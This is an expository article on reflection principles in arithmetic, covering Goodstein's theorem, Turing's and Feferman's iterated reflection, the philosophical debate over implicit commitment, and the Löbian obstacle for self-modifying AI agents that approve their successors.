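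Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, shows that uniform reflection does not have this limit. The theorem concerns sequences that start with any number, written in base 2 with its exponents also in base 2. Replacing every 2 by a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, replacing every 3 by a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an enormously long time. The theorem states that every such sequence nevertheless reaches 0. It holds because replacing the base by ω in each term gives a descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀, and such a sequence must end.

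In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem. The number of steps a Goodstein sequence takes to reach 0, as a function of its starting number m, eventually outgrows every function that PA can prove total. A function is provably total in PA if PA proves that some program for computing it halts on every input.

Local reflection does not help PA prove Goodstein's theorem. Suppose PA proved the theorem using a true Π1 sentence "every number has property P". (Finitely many such sentences can be combined into one.) Consider a program that, given m, searches for both the end of the Goodstein sequence starting at m and a number without property P, and stops when it finds either. PA would prove that this program always halts. Since every number has property P, the program in fact always finds the end of the sequence. PA would therefore prove the totality of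 a function that grows faster than any function PA can prove total, which is impossible.

Adding uniform reflection to PA proves Goodstein's theorem. For each m, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from m reaches 0, using transfinite induction up to an ordinal that depends on m. These proofs follow the same method for every m, and PA proves that the method always works. So PA proves "for every m, it is provable that the sequence from m reaches 0", and uniform reflection then gives "for every m, the sequence from m reaches 0". The corresponding instances of local reflection add nothing, because PA already proves each of them.

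Freund states the result in terms of a standard fast-growing function, F_ε₀. PA does not prove that F_ε₀ is total, but PA with uniform reflection for Π2 formulas does.

### Adding reflection again and again

The theory T + Rfn(T) has its own reflection schema, which one can add in turn. Starting from T₀ = T, this gives T₁ = T₀ + Rfn(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Rfn(T₁), and so on. The union of these theories is T_ω, the next theory is T_{ω+1}, and the process continues through the ordinals. Turing used this process in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) to see how far one could escape Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

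Turing iterated full local reflection, adding the axiom "if some number codes a proof of F, then F" for every proposition F at each step. He started from a version of the system of *Principia Mathematica*, not PA. The proof of his main result uses only the instance for the refutable sentence ¬(0=0), which amounts to consistency, and this may be why accounts differ on what he added. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) attaches his result to iterated consistency, and Frittaion also credits him with the idea of iterating consistency. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2025) describes the steps as local reflection, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* has local reflection for Π2 sentences only.

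That result, restated for PA, is that for every true Π1 sentence θ, some version of T_ω+1 proves θ. There are different versions because a reflection axiom for T_ω contains a formula for provability in T_ω, and this formula depends on a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Programs that list the same axioms can still produce different reflection axioms at the next step.

Turing's proof exploits this freedom. Let θ be "every number has property P". A program can make use of its own code, so one can write a program that does the following on input n:

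1. It checks whether 0, 1, ..., n all have property P.
2. If they do, it outputs a description of T_n.
3. If it finds a counterexample, it outputs a description of T_ω+1 instead, where T_ω is the union of all the theories that this same program describes.

If θ is true, the program never finds a counterexample, and T_ω is the theory one would expect. If θ were false, T_ω would contain T_ω+1, which proves that T_ω is consistent. T_ω would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if T_ω is consistent, then θ is true. Since T_ω+1 proves that T_ω is consistent, it also proves θ.

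Turing expected the progression to prove every true Π2 sentence too, but could not show it, and in 1962 Feferman showed that it does not. The upper limit on what adding local reflection once can prove also holds at every later stage, by the same argument. Iterating local reflection over PA, along any ordinal and with any program, therefore gives only consequences of PA together with the true Π1 sentences. Turing's construction shows that it gives all of these. Iterating consistency gives exactly the same sentences.

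Feferman also proved that if one adds uniform reflection at each step, every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). His proof was notoriously difficult. Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler ones, the first of which has three steps:

1. For any arithmetical sentence φ, one can write a program that computes a linear order L which is a well-order exactly when φ is true.
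2. PA with transfinite induction along L proves φ.
3. Iterating uniform reflection along L, with one extra element at the top, proves every case of this induction.

The third step has the same form as the proof of Goodstein's theorem. The theory at each point of L proves that the theories at earlier points prove the earlier cases, and then derives those cases by uniform reflection. Löb's theorem combines these steps, so the argument does not itself need induction along L.

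They also found that every true Π_(2n+1) sentence is provable by iterating along some order of length ωⁿ+1. For n ≥ 1, some true Π_2n sentence cannot be proved by iterating along any order of length ωⁿ or less. When n = 1, length ω+1 is enough for every true Π3 sentence, and some true Π2 sentence needs at least that length. These bounds assume that the iteration may use any computable well-order that PA proves to be a linear order. With the stricter system of ordinal notations that Feferman used, their upper bound is ωⁿ⁺¹+1.

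### Why this is not a way to discover truths

Adding reflection repeatedly does not give us a way to settle every question of arithmetic, as Turing had already seen. He wrote that his own theorem "as usual is of no value". It showed that his progression could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, if true, but only if one accepted a certain formula as standing for an ordinal, which already meant assuming that Fermat's Last Theorem was true.

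The same is true of the program above, which describes the intended sequence of theories only if θ is true. Anyone who wants to trust T_ω+1 because it comes from adding reflection step by step must therefore first know θ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the proof does not need the infinitely many stages below ω. One could get the same effect with an odd description of PA itself, which lists the axioms of PA and adds 0=1 if a counterexample to θ turns up. If θ is true, this list contains exactly the axioms of PA, yet the statement that the theory so described is consistent implies θ.

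In Feferman's theorem, the order L depends on φ. If φ is false, L has an infinite descending sequence, so knowing that L is a well-order amounts to knowing that φ is true.

Turing had hoped that the ordinal needed to prove a theorem would measure the theorem's depth. He had in mind large ordinals with simple descriptions, but found "small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way". Pakhomov and colleagues therefore read the upper bound in Feferman's theorem as a negative result, since the length of the iteration does not measure a sentence's strength if every presentation of the ordinals is allowed. With natural presentations, the number of iterations needed to obtain a theory does reflect the theory's strength, and proof theorists use it to measure that strength.

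## How the schema came to express trust in one's own proofs

Adding reflection to a theory makes it stronger, but the added strength alone is no reason to believe the new axioms. Turing's reason in 1939 was that they are "seen intuitively to be correct". In 1962 Feferman wrote, more specifically, that the axioms a reflection principle adds "express a certain trust" in the existing axioms.

By 1991 Feferman had built a larger view on this. Gödel's theorems show that no single formal system captures all of mathematical thought. In a passage that Nicolai and Piazza quote in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (2019), Feferman argued that the theorems also point to ever larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". He used reflection principles to generate these systems. On this view, someone who accepts PA and then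 adds "if PA proves φ, then φ" only spells out what accepting PA already involved.

### The implicit commitment thesis

In 2015 the philosopher Walter Dean named this idea the implicit commitment thesis and stated it in general form, in order to criticise it. According to the thesis, anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory T is *thereby* committed, without needing new evidence, to further statements in T's language that T neither proves nor refutes. The usual candidates are Con(T) and other unprovable instances of local reflection.

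One familiar argument for the thesis is that believing T means believing that things are as T describes them, and the schema states just that. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, finds this argument evocative but imprecise. Another argument is that if T's axioms are true and the rules of logic preserve truth, then everything T proves is true, by induction on the length of proofs. But this argument needs a theory of truth that allows such an induction, and T together with that theory proves every instance of the schema. The commitment is then explicit, and the question becomes why anyone should accept the theory of truth.

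### Dean's objection

Dean pointed out that some philosophers treat a particular theory as the limit of what a certain conception of number can justify. He called a theory "epistemically stable" if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements the theory does not prove.

One of Dean's examples is William Tait's account of finitism. Tait's finitist works with finite sequences and with operations built up by repeating simple steps, and Tait argued that such reasoning yields exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic. Adding uniform reflection to that theory would give the finitist all of PA. On this account, the finitist cannot even prove the theory's consistency, since the theory itself does not prove it.

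The other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures the truths one can perceive directly by grasping the structure of the natural numbers. Gödel's sentence for PA is true, but to see this one has to understand it as a statement about provability in PA and recognize that PA is consistent. Isaacson thought both steps involve hidden higher-order concepts. Someone who holds this view can still believe Con(PA), but not merely because they accept PA.

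Nicolai and Piazza add a more extreme case, Edward Nelson, who doubted that 2ⁿ exists for every number n. Nelson could not accept uniform reflection even for pure logic, which has no axioms about numbers. For each number m, logic proves "if φ(0), and φ(x) always implies φ(x+1), then φ(m)" by applying the same rule m times. Uniform reflection combines these theorems into a single statement about all m, which is the induction axiom for φ. (Nelson's theory cannot always prove that such long proofs exist, but Nicolai and Piazza get the same result with shorter ones.) Accepting uniform reflection would therefore commit Nelson to all of PA, including the existence of every 2ⁿ.

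Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, derives a contradiction between the thesis and stability from three assumptions: if there is a coherent rationale for accepting a theory, it is possible to accept it; being committed to a statement means being obliged to accept it; and accepting a theory means accepting its axioms. Given these, stability implies that someone could accept the theory without further obligations, which the thesis rules out. Colclough thinks all three assumptions would be hard to deny.

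### Brauer: certainty carries over

Brauer defends a narrower thesis. It concerns mathematical certainty, which means having no mathematical grounds for doubt. (Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist do not count.) Suppose someone is certain of T's axioms under a description that they recognise as listing things they accept. Brauer argues that they are then in a position to be certain of every instance of local reflection for T. The argument has two premises:

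1. It is certain that if T's axioms hold and φ is provable from them, then φ holds.
2. If an implication and its "if" part are both certain, so is its "then" part.

By premise 1, it is certain that if the axioms hold, then "if φ is provable, then φ" holds too. The axioms are certain, so by premise 2 this instance of the schema is also certain.

The argument depends mainly on Premise 1, which is itself close to being a reflection principle. If T has finitely many axioms, let α be their conjunction. The premise then amounts to certainty about "if logic proves α → φ, then α → φ", which is an instance of local reflection for pure logic. PA proves all such instances. But no consistent arithmetical sentence implies all the axioms of PA, so for PA itself the premise cannot be reduced to reflection for logic in this way. Brauer takes the premise to be obvious. It is hard to doubt, but it would not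 persuade someone who wanted an independent reason to believe the schema.

Brauer also doubts that the argument extends to much weaker kinds of justification. If justified belief in the axioms always put one in a position to justifiably believe whatever they prove, then anyone who justifiably believed an inconsistent theory would be in a position to justifiably believe 0=1. Nobody is ever in that position, so nobody could justifiably believe an inconsistent theory, which makes this notion of justification very demanding. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) defends a weaker claim, that reflecting on a theory one accepts can warrant belief in new principles without justifying them.

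Brauer replies to Dean's first example that Tait's finitist accepts each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic but never the theory as a whole, because describing the whole theory requires a general notion of function, which the finitist lacks. Brauer partly concedes the second example. A very intelligent animal might grasp the axioms of PA and reason with them without having a general concept of proof. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to those who have this concept.

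### Two opposite conclusions

Nicolai and Piazza argue instead that anyone who accepts T is committed to a "semantic core", which consists of axioms for truth and the statement that all of T's axioms are true. If T contains a modest amount of arithmetic, the core proves no new sentences in T's language, so Isaacson's position can accommodate it.

The core implies that T's axioms are true and that the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ preserves truth, but it does not prove that every theorem of T is true. That proof needs induction for a statement about truth, and the core allows induction only for statements in T's original language. Feferman would extend induction to statements about truth, but Isaacson would not. The appeal to the core keeps the idea of implicit commitment but gives up the claim that everyone who accepts T is committed to the schema. On this account, accepting T does not by itself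 commit anyone to Con(T).

Łełyk and Nicolai reached the opposite conclusion in *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022). They proposed two principles about what accepting a theory involves, which Łełyk and Nicolai restated in slightly weaker form in 2023:

- **Invariance.** Suppose a simple procedure turns every proof in T′ into a proof of the same sentence in T, and a weak theory can verify this. Then accepting T brings all the commitments of accepting T′.
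- **Axiomatic reflection.** Suppose a weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T. Then accepting T commits one to ∀x φ(x).

Neither principle forces anyone beyond PA on its own. Together they yield reflection:

1. T proves "if 0 codes a T-proof of φ, then φ", "if 1 codes a T-proof of φ, then φ", and so on. A simple procedure produces all these proofs.
2. Let T′ be T with all these sentences as extra axioms. It has the same theorems as T.
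3. By axiomatic reflection, accepting T′ commits one to "for every y, if y codes a T-proof of φ, then φ". This is equivalent to Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ.
4. By invariance, accepting T brings the same commitment.

The same argument for formulas φ(x) gives uniform reflection. The two principles demand nothing more, since the theorems of T + RFN(T) satisfy both.

Łełyk and Nicolai conclude that no theory is epistemically stable. In their view, nobody can accept PA without a general notion of what an axiom of PA is, and that is enough for the argument to apply. A defender of Isaacson could still reject invariance. The defender might trust PA because its axioms describe the natural numbers in an evident way, and the extra axioms of T′ are not evident in that sense. But the defender would then have to treat two theories differently while knowing that both prove the same sentences.

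The derivation shows what follows from accepting a theory, whether or not the theory deserves acceptance. For example, U, the consistent theory with the false axiom ¬Con(PA), is inconsistent with its own reflection schema, so anyone who accepted U would be committed to a contradiction.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

The philosophical debate is about what else people should accept if they accept a theory. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, encountered the same schema in a design question. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, they ask when an agent that reasons by proof would approve the construction of a similar agent. "Tiling" refers to a design that repeats from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

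Suppose an agent has a goal G and takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action achieves G. It considers building a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The successor may face situations that the first agent has not foreseen, so the first agent cannot simply check each future action in advance. It has to rely on what it knows about the successor's design:

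1. The successor takes action b only if it has found a T-proof of "if the successor does b, then G". The first agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So if the successor does b, then "if the successor does b, then G" is provable in T.
3. So if the successor does b, then G.

The step from line 2 to line 3 requires the instance Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, where φ is "if the successor does b, then G". By Löb's theorem, T proves this instance only if it already proves φ. The first agent can therefore approve the successor in this way only if it can prove for itself that b achieves the goal, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle.

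The difficulty arises because the first agent must approve the successor before the successor's proofs exist. If the successor handed over its proof first, the first agent could check it and accept the conclusion, because T proves reflection for any one given proof. Since the approval has to cover every action the successor might take, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state the principle with a variable for the action, which makes it uniform reflection.

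A stronger theory gets past the obstacle, but only for a while. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with uniform reflection for Tₙ added. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ contains the reflection principle it needs. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The chain then stops, after three successors, because T₀ has no reflection principle for itself. (The last agent could still approve one with a weaker theory, such as a finite part of PA if T₀ is PA.)

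Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the chain of successors. An agent using T_ω, the union of all the Tₙ, can approve a successor at any finite level, but only finitely many more can follow before the chain reaches T₀. An agent trying to improve itself would have to give up some of its ability to prove things each time it built a successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described technical ways around this difficulty, which they regarded as only partial solutions. They did not claim that the difficulty would prevent anyone from building AI.

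### Does trust require a proof?

For agents that reason by logic and share the same axioms, LessWrong's short reference page *Tiling Agents* explicitly describes trust as coming from a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true.

One objection in the discussion of the LessWrong essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* is that trusting a sound reasoner does not require proving its soundness. If T is sound, the successor's actions will achieve the goal whether or not the first agent can prove it. The designers could therefore add a rule allowing an agent to build any successor that acts only on T-proofs. Mathematicians similarly rely on PA without deriving its soundness from PA.

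This seems right for a single successor. The successor is reliable because T is sound, and a proof of soundness would not make it more reliable. But if the successors were also to have the new rule, they would no longer act only on T-proofs, so the rule would have to allow successors that follow the rule itself. If the goal is to complete a task, each agent could then build another and leave the task to it, and the task would never be done. The danger is smaller if the goal is only to avoid some harm.

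Later work discusses trust without mentioning proofs. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description on the Alignment Forum, treats tiling as the question of when one agent will choose to modify another, or more broadly, "when can one intelligence trust another?" *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of modification, so that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify the other.

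### Agents that reason by probability

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can give every instance of the schema a high probability despite Löb's theorem, because a high probability is not a proof in T. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues set out to show this.

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Such an agent has a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which change the actions the policy assigns to other observations. They prove three theorems, each giving conditions under which the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

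The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem's only assumption is that a policy's value depends on the behaviour it produces. For every policy that includes self-modification, another behaves the same way without it, so self-modification brings no gain. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has no later decision to trust, and because no realistic agent could plan for every situation in advance.

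The second theorem concerns an agent that chooses each action separately and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good to the agent. Demski and colleagues object that this makes self-trust rest on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

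The third theorem lets the agent reason about its own decision procedure. The agent is certain that it will follow the procedure, but need not know which actions the procedure will select. A self-modification may change only one entry in the policy, and may not force further self-modifications. The theorem also assumes that the agent's separate choices fit together, and that forcing a future action is worth exactly as much as if the policy had contained it all along. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

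1. Forcing a future action is no better than having the best possible action in its place.
2. Having the best action there is no better than leaving the choice to the decision procedure.
3. The agent already expects to leave the choice to the procedure, so it gains nothing by forcing the action.

Step 2 assumes Faith in Joint Argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value. The agent must expect at least as much from "whatever action my procedure selects as best" as it would from the best action if it knew which one that was. This assumption is similar to the reflection instance for the proof-based agent, because it lets the agent infer how good a decision will be from how it will be made. Löb's theorem does not rule out the assumption, but the agent still needs some basis for this confidence.

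Demski and colleagues consider the assumption too strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, and the framework they cite for doing this without contradiction is not computationally feasible. They regard all three results as preliminary sketches and think a realistic theorem would have to deal with agents that have not yet worked out all the consequences of their beliefs.

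A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by allowing the agent to underestimate the value of its future choice by up to ε. The error does not grow in the proof, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. But the same bound must hold for every self-modification available to the agent, and the obstacle goes away over time only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.
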